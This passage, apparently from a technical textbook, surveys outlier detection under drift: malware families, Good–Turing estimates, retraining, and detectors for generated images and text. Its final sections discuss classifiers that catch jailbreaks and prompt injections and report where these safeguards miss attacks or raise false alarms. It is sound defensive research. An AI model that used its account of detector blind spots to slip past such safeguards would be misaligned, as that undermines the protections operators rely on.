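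4. If the result is above 3.5 for every known family, it flags the sample. Analysts begin with the flagged samples that are farthest from their nearest centre.

Suppose a tight family has a median distance of 2 from its centre and a typical deviation of 0.5. A sample 5 units from that centre scores (5 − 2)/0.5 = 6, so it doesn't fit. The same sample is 7 units from the centre of a looser family, whose median distance is 4 and typical deviation is 1.5. It scores (7 − 4)/1.5 = 2 there, so it fits that family and the system does not flag it.

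Yang and colleagues tested CADE on eight families of Android malware and on network traffic with three kinds of attack. They held out one family or attack at a time and counted how many samples an analyst would inspect to find it. The table gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of inspected samples that were new with the share of new samples that the analyst found.

| Method | Android malware | Network attacks |
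|---|---|---|
| CADE | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Transcend, an earlier system | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Similar network that ignores family labels | 0.72 | 0.74 |

On the Android data, the analyst would inspect about as many samples as there were new ones to find. These scores are somewhat optimistic because they assume the analyst stops at the best possible point in the list.

A security company also provided 20,613 samples of Windows malware from 395 families. With ten known families, CADE detected 153 of 160 unseen families, with an F1 score of 0.95. With fifteen, it detected 140 of 155, with an F1 score of 0.87. Most false alarms were variants of known families that had moved farther from their training examples than the unseen families were. A large distance can therefore indicate that a sample is unfamiliar, but not whether it comes from a new family or is a changed variant of a known one.

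Someone still has to label the flagged samples, and even specialists can disagree. Yang and colleagues left the Android malware family Opfake out of their tests because antivirus programs often disagreed about whether a sample was Opfake or a similar family, FakeInstaller. CADE also helps analysts by picking out the features that separate a flagged sample from its nearest family. For a sample of FakeDoc, which signs victims up to paid text-message services, it picked 42 of more than 1,000 features, many of which concerned reading and sending text messages.

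### Whether the next outlier will be of a new type

Correct labels for yesterday's outliers help only if tomorrow's are similar. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a rough measure of how often they will not be. If an owner has collected n outliers and N₁ of their types have turned up exactly once, then

P(next outlier is of an unseen type) ≈ N₁ / n

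If we pick one of the n collected outliers at random, the chance that no other outlier in the collection shares its type is N₁/n, where N₁ is the number of types that appear once. The next outlier to arrive is compared with n others instead of n − 1, so its chance of being a new type is almost the same. So if 1,000 outliers include 60 types that appear once, about 6% of the next outliers will be of types the owner has never seen.

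How quickly more data reduces this share depends on how common the types are. With 100 equally common types, the chance that a given type is still missing after n examples is 0.99ⁿ, which is also the expected unseen share. The second case in the table has a long tail of rare types, with the frequency of the kth most common type proportional to 1/k², and its unseen share is about 0.69/√n.

| Outliers collected | 100 equally common types | Frequencies falling as 1/k² |
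|---|---|---|
| 125 | 28% | 6.2% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 2,000 | Practically 0 | 1.5% |
| 8,000 | Practically 0 | 0.8% |

With equally common types, about 70 more examples halve the unseen share at any stage. With a long tail, each halving takes four times as much data. An owner with 500 labelled outliers would need 1,500 more to get from 3.1% to 1.5%, and another 6,000 to get to 0.8%. Malware seems closer to the long-tailed case. Yang and colleagues trained on at most the fifteen largest of the 395 Windows families, because they needed enough samples of each. Almost all the "unseen" families in their test were ones they had left out of training.

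A detector can catch some outliers of types it has never seen. In Zaro's tests on network traffic, the random forest caught 76% of attacks from held-out families on average, and the neural networks caught about 25%. If 6% of future attacks were of new types and these rates held, new types would cause the random forest to miss about 1.4% of all attacks and the neural networks about 4.5%. How many outliers count as new also depends on how types are defined. Sucrose and sorbitol could be two types or one, "sugars", and finer divisions produce more types that appear only once.

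The estimate assumes that the collected outliers are a random sample of those that will arrive. The analysts' records in the earlier example break this assumption because they leave out most of what the detector accepts. A type that the detector always accepts would never be counted, so the analysts could conclude that few new types remain just when the detector is missing many. Random checks of accepted inputs avoid this bias.

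The estimate fails altogether when an adversary chooses new types. An attacker who knows which 940 of the last 1,000 attacks belonged to common types need not follow those proportions in future attacks. If the attacker can always invent a new type, the unseen share can reach 100%, whatever the estimate was.

### What retraining achieved for malware

Yang and colleagues tested how much a few labels can help. They trained a classifier to separate malicious Android apps from harmless ones on a collection from 2010–2012. Its F1 score was only 0.70 on a collection that extended to 2014. They split the newer collection randomly in half, took samples to label from one half, and tested the retrained classifier on the other.

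| System that chose the samples | No new labels | 100 labels | 150 labels | 250 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADE | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Transcend | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

A hundred labels repaired most of the loss, an impressive result for a collection of nearly 19,000 apps. But the apps were divided at random, so the labelled samples resembled the test samples. In practice, the detector's owner would label this month's samples and use the retrained detector on next month's, which may be less similar. The comparison also doesn't include labelling randomly chosen samples, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing them well. It is also unclear whether the labels helped with unseen malware families or with new versions of old ones, because the newer malicious apps could include both.

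An update also has to arrive in time. Suppose an attack sends 1,000 samples at a steady rate over ten days, and the owner takes seven days to notice it, label examples, retrain the detector and install the new version. At best, the update stops the last 300 samples. Retraining also doesn't help with a type of outlier that appears only once.

Retraining continually shortens the delay but takes more computation. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) investigated whether they could retrain a classifier less often without losing much accuracy. They took the five largest families from a collection of Android malware, 23,190 samples in all, and sorted each family by date into batches of 50. The classifier had to distinguish one family, as it changed over the years, from a fixed set of samples of another.

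They compared never retraining a classifier with retraining it on every batch and retraining it only when a monitor detected a change. Their best monitor was a one-class support vector machine. It learned the region that one batch occupied, then measured the ratio of outliers to inliers in later batches. They retrained the classifier if the ratio changed by more than a set threshold.

A neural network that was never retrained averaged 82.5% accuracy. Retraining on every batch raised this to 96.7%. Retraining only when the monitor detected a change gave 94.9%, with over 65% fewer retrainings. The benefit for the changing family was probably larger than these averages suggest, because half of each test consisted of the same 20 samples from the other family. If the original network classified all of those correctly, it classified only 65% of the changing family's samples correctly.

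Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned their classifiers on the test samples because the batches were too small for a separate tuning set, and they describe the results as an upper bound. Their measure of efficiency counts retrainings but not labels. Each batch contained samples of only one family, so someone had to identify the family before the monitor could run. The method would save computing time but might not save an analyst much time.

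All the families in this study were known from the start, so it measures how well retraining keeps up with change within a family. CADE's tests with held-out families measure detection before retraining. Neither study measures whether retraining on this year's new families helps detect the different ones that appear next year, which is the most important question for an under-specified outlier class.

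### Telling missing outliers from concept drift

An owner who retrains needs to know whether the old labels are still correct, because that determines whether to keep the old examples. Unlabelled inputs can provide some evidence. Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009), in *Integrating Novel Class Detection with Classification for Concept-Drifting Data Streams*, cover the training data with spheres and look for inputs outside all of them. They note that noise, drift or too little training data can also put an input outside the spheres. They therefore declare a new class only if enough of these outliers are closer to one another than to any known class. Each outlier's score is

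(b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is an outlier's average distance from the nearest other outliers, and b is its average distance from the nearest members of the closest known class. If a laboratory receives 30 sucrose samples, each might have a = 1 and b = 4, which gives a score of 0.75. Enough positive scores indicate a new class. But if it receives only one sucrose sample, and the nearest other outliers are salts and acids 6 units away, the score is (4 − 6)/6 = −0.33. The method would therefore overlook many different substances that each turn up once. It could also mistake a known class for a new one if the whole class moved to an empty region.

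A more recent method, by Shang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Novelty-aware concept drift detection for neural networks*, checks whether the familiar inputs have changed too. For all the inputs that a network assigns to one class, it measures the distance from a fixed reference point in one of the network's hidden layers. It expects new classes to produce the largest distances, so it discards those and compares the rest with the training data:

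- If the rest differ from the training data, it reports concept drift.
- If the rest match but the full set does not, it reports a new class.
- If both match, it reports no change.

Suppose the solvent device accepts 1,000 samples, of which 100 are sucrose. If the method discards the farthest 200, the sucrose should be among them, and the remaining 800 should match the training data. If the instrument had instead gone slightly out of adjustment, every spectrum would have shifted, and the remaining 800 would not match.

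In the second case, the inputs changed but the correct labels did not, so it is not concept drift in the narrow sense. Shang and colleagues also simulated drift by slightly shifting all the inputs, and they simulated a new class by shifting a fifth of them further. The method therefore separates widespread changes from local ones. If a new regulation added brominated solvents to the targets, the spectra would stay the same and the method would report nothing. It could also report a new class when a software update gave some harmless events an unfamiliar form.

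Detecting a change that affects only the labels requires new labels, though perhaps not many. In *Time to Retrain?*, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) group recent inputs into clusters and ask experts to label an example from each. They spread these labels to neighbouring inputs and train a second model on the result. If the second model's predictions increasingly differ from those of the model in use, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed.

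They tested this on a month of router data from the telecommunications company Ericsson, in which equipment upgrades had twice changed the signs of coming congestion. Their method needed labels for 0.6% of the data, or about 280 points, whereas an earlier method, ECHO, needed 48.1%. Both found the two changes, but 71.4% of the new method's alarms were correct, compared with 14.3% for ECHO. Retraining after these alarms raised accuracy only from 96.6% to 96.8%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because congestion was so rare that always predicting "no congestion" would have been about 96% accurate.

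This approach is less suited to rare outliers. Pham and colleagues normally look for clusters of at least ten among the latest 1,000 inputs. If one sample in 500 were sucrose, each set of 1,000 would contain about two, too few to form a cluster and prompt a request for a label.

Once an owner has collected and labelled some recent errors, three checks can narrow down the cause. The most direct is to relabel old examples under today's rule, without looking at the old labels. If a regulation has reclassified brominated solvents and they make up 5% of the old samples, a random draw of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Labellers also make mistakes, so the owner should look for a pattern, such as changed labels that all concern brominated solvents.

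The owner can also measure the distance from each misclassified input to the nearest training example, and do the same for recent inputs that the detector classified correctly. If 30 of 40 false acceptances lie farther away than almost all the correctly classified inputs, the training data probably lack some kinds of outlier. If the distant errors are mostly false rejections, the missing examples are more likely to be from the target class.

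The last check is to train one model on all the data and another on recent data only, then test both on later examples that neither has used. If the old examples are still representative, the first model should usually do better because it has more training data. If the second does better, the old data are making the first model worse, but their labels may still be correct, as in the earlier example with 2,000 old and 2,000 new samples. Relabelling distinguishes that situation from concept drift.

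| Cause | Old examples under today's rule | Where the errors lie | Adding old data to recent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing outliers, unlike the targets | Same labels | Far from the training data | Usually helps |
| New outliers that look like targets | Same labels | Among the targets | Can do harm |
| Concept drift | Some labels change | Often among familiar inputs | Does harm until someone corrects the labels |

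The repair depends on why the detector fails. After concept drift, the owner has to correct or discard the old labels, however robust the method is. If new outliers look like targets, the owner needs to add a measurement that distinguishes them and retrain. If the outliers missing from the training data are unlike the targets, the owner can keep the old examples, add the new ones and retrain. But if many outliers still belong to types seen only once, new types will keep appearing after each retraining, so the owner also needs a detector that rejects unfamiliar inputs or abstains on them.

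## Detectors of AI-generated content and harmful prompts

New types of outlier appear constantly, because companies keep releasing image and text generators and users keep thinking of new requests. The definition of an outlier usually stays the same, since a fake image from a new generator is still fake, but it does change in some cases, such as when a service revises its usage policy. It can also be unclear which class to treat as the target, because real photographs, human writing and ordinary requests are all very broad classes.

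### Generated images and the "sink" class

If a detector's target class is real photographs and its outliers are generated images, a false acceptance is a fake that passes as a photograph. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, tested a neural network trained on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 fakes from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN).

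They then tested it on images from other generators. CycleGAN and GauGAN are also GANs. LDM and Guided are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. DALL-E builds an image piece by piece, and they tested an open-source version of it.

| Generator | Photographs labelled real | Fakes labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
| GauGAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
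| LDM | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Guided | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| DALL-E | 99.6% | 4.9% |

On the last three generators, the network's overall accuracy was 51–52%, about the same as chance, because it labelled almost everything as real.

GANs tend to leave a repeated pattern in the fine detail of their images. Ojha and colleagues suggest that the network learned to detect this pattern and little else, because that was enough to separate the training classes. "Real" then became what they call a sink class, which holds anything without the pattern. Suppose, for simplicity, that the pattern has a strength of about 5 in ProGAN images and 0 in photographs. A threshold of 2.5 separates the two perfectly, but the pattern's strength is also about 0 in images from diffusion models, so the network classifies them as photographs.

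The network was trained on many varied photographs but still learned a boundary around the fakes. A well-sampled target class is therefore not enough to make a two-class method learn what the targets have in common.

Ojha and colleagues got much better results by using CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, without changing its features. They gave each new image the label of the most similar stored image, and the stored fakes still came only from ProGAN. This method was 82–84% accurate on images from diffusion models and DALL-E, compared with 53–58% for networks trained to detect fakes. CLIP's design does not explain the improvement, because accuracy on LDM fell to about 51% when they trained a CLIP network to separate ProGAN fakes from photographs.

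This remedy is the two-class nearest-neighbour method, not a one-sided one, and it accepted about 80% of the new chemicals in the solvent experiment. It worked here because its features had not been narrowed to one generator's pattern, though it was still only about 70% accurate on Guided. All these generators date from 2022 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the explanation of the failure is likely to remain valid for longer.

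Ojha and colleagues also trained the standard network on LDM images instead of ProGAN images. It then did badly on GANs. Its average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above photographs, was 60%, compared with 97% for a simple classifier that used CLIP's features. Replacing old fakes with new ones had only moved the network's weakness from one family of generators to the other.

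An owner who retrains should therefore keep the old fakes and add the new ones. Correct labels are unusually easy to get, because anyone who can run a new generator can make thousands of certainly fake images, whereas an analyst has to identify each example of malware. The evidence favours using broad pretrained features for generators the owner cannot yet run, and retraining once the owner can run them.

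A change in the definition of "fake" needs a different remedy. Most of these tests concern images generated entirely by software, but some generators can also add an object, such as a chair, to a photograph. If a platform decided to count such photographs as fake, it would have to find and relabel any that it had previously labelled "real".

### Whether human or machine text should be the target

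Most detectors of machine-written text use two classes, and so treat human writing as one coherent category. In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that human writing varies too much with author, genre and subject for any collection to cover it, whereas machine text comes from a limited number of language models with similar statistical patterns. They therefore make machine text the target class and treat human text as the outliers.

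They support this with measurements on DeepFake, a dataset of text from 27 language models and human text from ten areas, such as news and reviews. The average distance was 0.30 between two machine texts and 0.47 between two human texts. In RAID, a second dataset that includes texts altered to mislead detectors, these averages were 0.19 and 0.87. The average distance between a human text and a machine text in RAID was 0.79, so human texts differed more from each other, on average, than from machine texts. However, the network that measured these distances was trained to place some texts close together and others far apart, so the distances may partly reflect that training.

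Zeng and colleagues also prove that a two-class detector can do almost perfectly in training and badly in use. If a classifier's training loss is within Δ of the minimum, its loss on real-world text can exceed the minimum by more than

0.9 × q × (D + 1) × Δ

Here q is the share of texts written by humans, and D measures how badly the training sample represents human writing. D + 1 is the average, across human texts met in use, of how many times more common that kind of text is in use than in training.

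Suppose half of all human writing belongs to kinds that supply 99% of the human training examples, and the other half to kinds that supply 1%. The ratios are 0.5/0.99 ≈ 0.5 and 0.5/0.01 = 50, which average about 25. If half of all texts are human, the extra loss in use can be more than 11 times Δ. The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that ordinary training would produce it. The same argument would apply to machine text if the training data left out some language models.

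Their direct comparison is better evidence. They trained Deep SVDD, the one-sided network that measures distance from a centre, on one class at a time. The area under the curve was 0.938 when the target class was machine text and 0.696 when it was human text.

Adding labelled human texts to the training improved the first figure to 0.983. An ordinary two-class output on the same kind of network scored 0.890. As in Wilkie and colleagues' tests on network attacks, known outliers were most useful when they helped to shape the features and the final decision still depended on distance from the target class. (The paper's comparisons with some other detectors are less reliable. For one of them, Binoculars, the table gives 0.617 and the text 0.881.)

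A detector that recognises known language models may misclassify a new model's output as human-written, much as the image network misclassified diffusion images as real. In that case, the new model's text is an unfamiliar target.

Zeng and colleagues tested this by holding out some language models and, in a separate test, some subject areas. They compared three versions of their method with DeTeCtive, an earlier detector that looks up similar stored texts. The first version uses Deep SVDD. The second uses HRN, which trains one classifier per family of language models. The third uses an energy method, which learns to tell the models apart and treats a text that fits none of them as human. The figures are areas under the curve.

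| Detector | New subject areas | New language models |
|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive | 0.765 | 0.843 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.979 | 0.934 |
| HRN | 0.980 | 0.952 |
| Energy method | 0.960 | 0.902 |

All three versions did worse on new language models than on new subjects, as expected if new models add unfamiliar targets. They still did far better than the image network did on diffusion models, likely in part because they were trained on many generators instead of one. A Deep SVDD version trained on RAID also separated GPT-4o's text from human text perfectly, but that test covered only one model and one collection of news texts.

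For general use, then, the evidence favours machine text as the target class, with examples from as many language models as possible. When a new model appears, the detector's owner can generate text with it and retrain, again knowing that the labels are correct. Treating human text as the target might suit a narrower task, such as checking whether a particular colleague wrote an email. The colleague's writing forms a compact class, and the outliers include text from machines and from everyone else.

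None of this deals with a change in what counts as machine text. Suppose a school prohibits generated essays and later also prohibits essays that a student wrote and a language model polished. Before retraining its detector, the school would have to relabel any polished essays in its collection that are labeled "human".

### Holding out whole datasets of harmful prompts

A prompt is the text that a language model receives. Companies use classifiers to catch prompts that request dangerous help, try to make the model break its safety rules (jailbreaks), or hide instructions in an email or document that the model processes (prompt injections). Researchers usually train these classifiers on several public datasets combined, then test them on random examples from the same datasets.

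*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares the usual test with one that leaves out a whole dataset at a time. It uses 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The main classifier was a logistic regression on the internal activations of Meta's open language model Llama-3.1-8B. Its area under the curve fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training. With three other language models, it fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

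The next table gives results for some of the held-out datasets at the classifier's default threshold. The last three datasets contain only ordinary text, so every flagged prompt in them is a false alarm.

| Held-out dataset | Contents | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Injections in the output of software tools | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% |
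| LLMail | Injections in emails | 71.4% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with added context | 42.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary business emails | 17.4% |
| 10k Prompts | Varied ordinary prompts | 7.6% |
| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | 0.4% |

Results on the same dataset could also depend heavily on the language model. The classifier that used Llama detected almost every InjecAgent attack, while one that used a small Qwen model detected none.

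The Enron result shows that the class of ordinary prompts is under-specified too. The classifier flagged only 0.8% of Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, but about one in six when it included none, even though business email is a common kind of text.

One possible cause is that the classifier learns to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only ordinary prompts, so recognising the source is enough to label their prompts correctly. Fomin found that a separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 89–97% accuracy, depending on the features it used. But he does not claim that this explains the whole gap. When he removed 14 features that depended on particular datasets, the area under the curve changed by only 0.001.

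Differences in labelling may also contribute, though he does not test this. Each dataset reflects its creators' idea of an attack, and one includes prompts meant to produce political bias. Leaving out a dataset can therefore deprive a classifier of a definition of an attack as well as a kind of example. If two datasets would label the same prompt differently, no classifier can match both labels, however robust it is.

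Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight or removing the information that identifies a prompt's source. They changed overall accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 1.75 percentage points to a gain of 0.7. Removing the source information raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Apparently, some of the information that identifies a prompt's source also helps identify attacks.

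New labelled examples seem to help much more. On jayavibhav, a dataset of attacks and ordinary prompts, accuracy was 69.1% when the training data excluded the dataset and 94.5% when it included other examples from it. For Mosscap, the figures were 79.4% and 99.5%. The two tests used somewhat different samples, but the gaps in accuracy suggest how much a detector's owner could gain by labelling prompts from a new source and retraining. Retraining would help with later prompts from that source, but accuracy could drop again on the next new source.

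### Training only on ordinary prompts

An owner could avoid collecting attacks altogether by making ordinary prompts the target. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, describe a one-sided detector of this kind, T3, which learned from about 40,000 safe prompts:

1. Three pretrained language networks each convert a prompt into a list of numbers.
2. For each network, T3 calculates four measures of how well the prompt fits among the safe ones. One is whether it lies as close to some safe prompt as that prompt's own near neighbours do, which resembles Glavin and Madden's nearest-neighbour rule.
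3. A one-class support vector machine or a set of Gaussians learns which values of these twelve measures are usual for safe prompts. T3 flags prompts with unusual values.

Ganguly and colleagues set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of the harmful examples, then counted false alarms on safe prompts. The table gives the range of false-alarm rates for the two versions of T3 and the lowest rate among the existing moderation systems they tested, most of which were trained on harmful examples.

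| Harmful examples | T3 | Best existing system |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive social media posts) | 2.0–2.5% | 51.7% |
| AdvBench | 15.8–17.3% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4–53.6% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench | 58.5–67.0% | 36.0% |
| BeaverTails | 78.5–87.6% | 72.7% |
| XSTest | 81.4–87.6% | 73.8% |

T3 did best on offensive posts, which look very unlike ordinary instructions, and worst on some datasets of harmful requests. Fomin's classifier also found HarmBench much harder than AdvBench, so the difficulty is not limited to one-sided methods. T3 did much better on one set of harmful requests reworded to look innocent, with a false-alarm rate of 4.4%, so it can detect some harmful requests that superficially resemble ordinary ones.

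If 100 of every 100,000 prompts are harmful, a filter that catches 95 of them would also flag about 2,000 harmless prompts at a false-alarm rate of 2.0%, and about 58,000 at 58.5%.

The low rates may also be too optimistic, because the safe test prompts came from the same collections as the safe training prompts, while the harmful ones came from elsewhere. T3 could therefore score well on OffensEval by flagging anything that reads like a social media post, including harmless posts. Its results in other languages may have the same problem. T3 was trained on English prompts, and its area under the curve was about 0.98 on toxic text in each of 14 languages. But if the safe test prompts are all in English, the test can't show whether T3 would also flag a harmless question in Japanese. Fomin's results for Enron emails suggest checking this by holding out whole collections of safe prompts too.

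Ganguly and colleagues tested safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, using OR-Bench. The false-alarm rate was 22–25% for T3 and 14.8% for LlamaGuard, a classifier trained on harmful requests. They also tested T3 on pairs of responses, treating the one people preferred as safe. Many of the preferred responses contained profanity, however, and the two responses in a pair were often nearly identical. No detector did much better than guessing. Fang and colleagues' theorems describe this overlap, which changing the target class does not remove.

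Ganguly and colleagues suggest combining a one-sided filter for unusual prompts with a system that can reason about the doubtful ones. The evidence supports using both kinds of method, since T3 was better on some datasets and existing systems were better on others. An owner who adds a one-sided filter still needs labelled harmful requests to catch harmful prompts that look ordinary, and varied harmless text to limit false alarms.

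If the usage policy changes, the owner has to correct the old examples before retraining the detector. Suppose a service allows questions about prescription drug doses and then prohibits them. If T3's safe examples included such questions, it would keep accepting them until the owner removed those examples and refit the detector. Refitting need not take much data, since T3 came close to its usual performance with about 1,000 safe prompts. With a two-class filter, the owner would have to relabel the old questions as prohibited and retrain.

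Another option is to use a language model that judges prompts according to written instructions, since the owner can add the new policy to the instructions without retraining. But small changes in wording can have large effects. Fomin gave the same Llama model four sets of instructions for finding malicious prompts. Depending on the instructions, it caught between 11% and 93% of prompt injections, and the version that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of ordinary prompts. An owner who rewrites the instructions therefore still needs to test them on examples labelled under the new policy.
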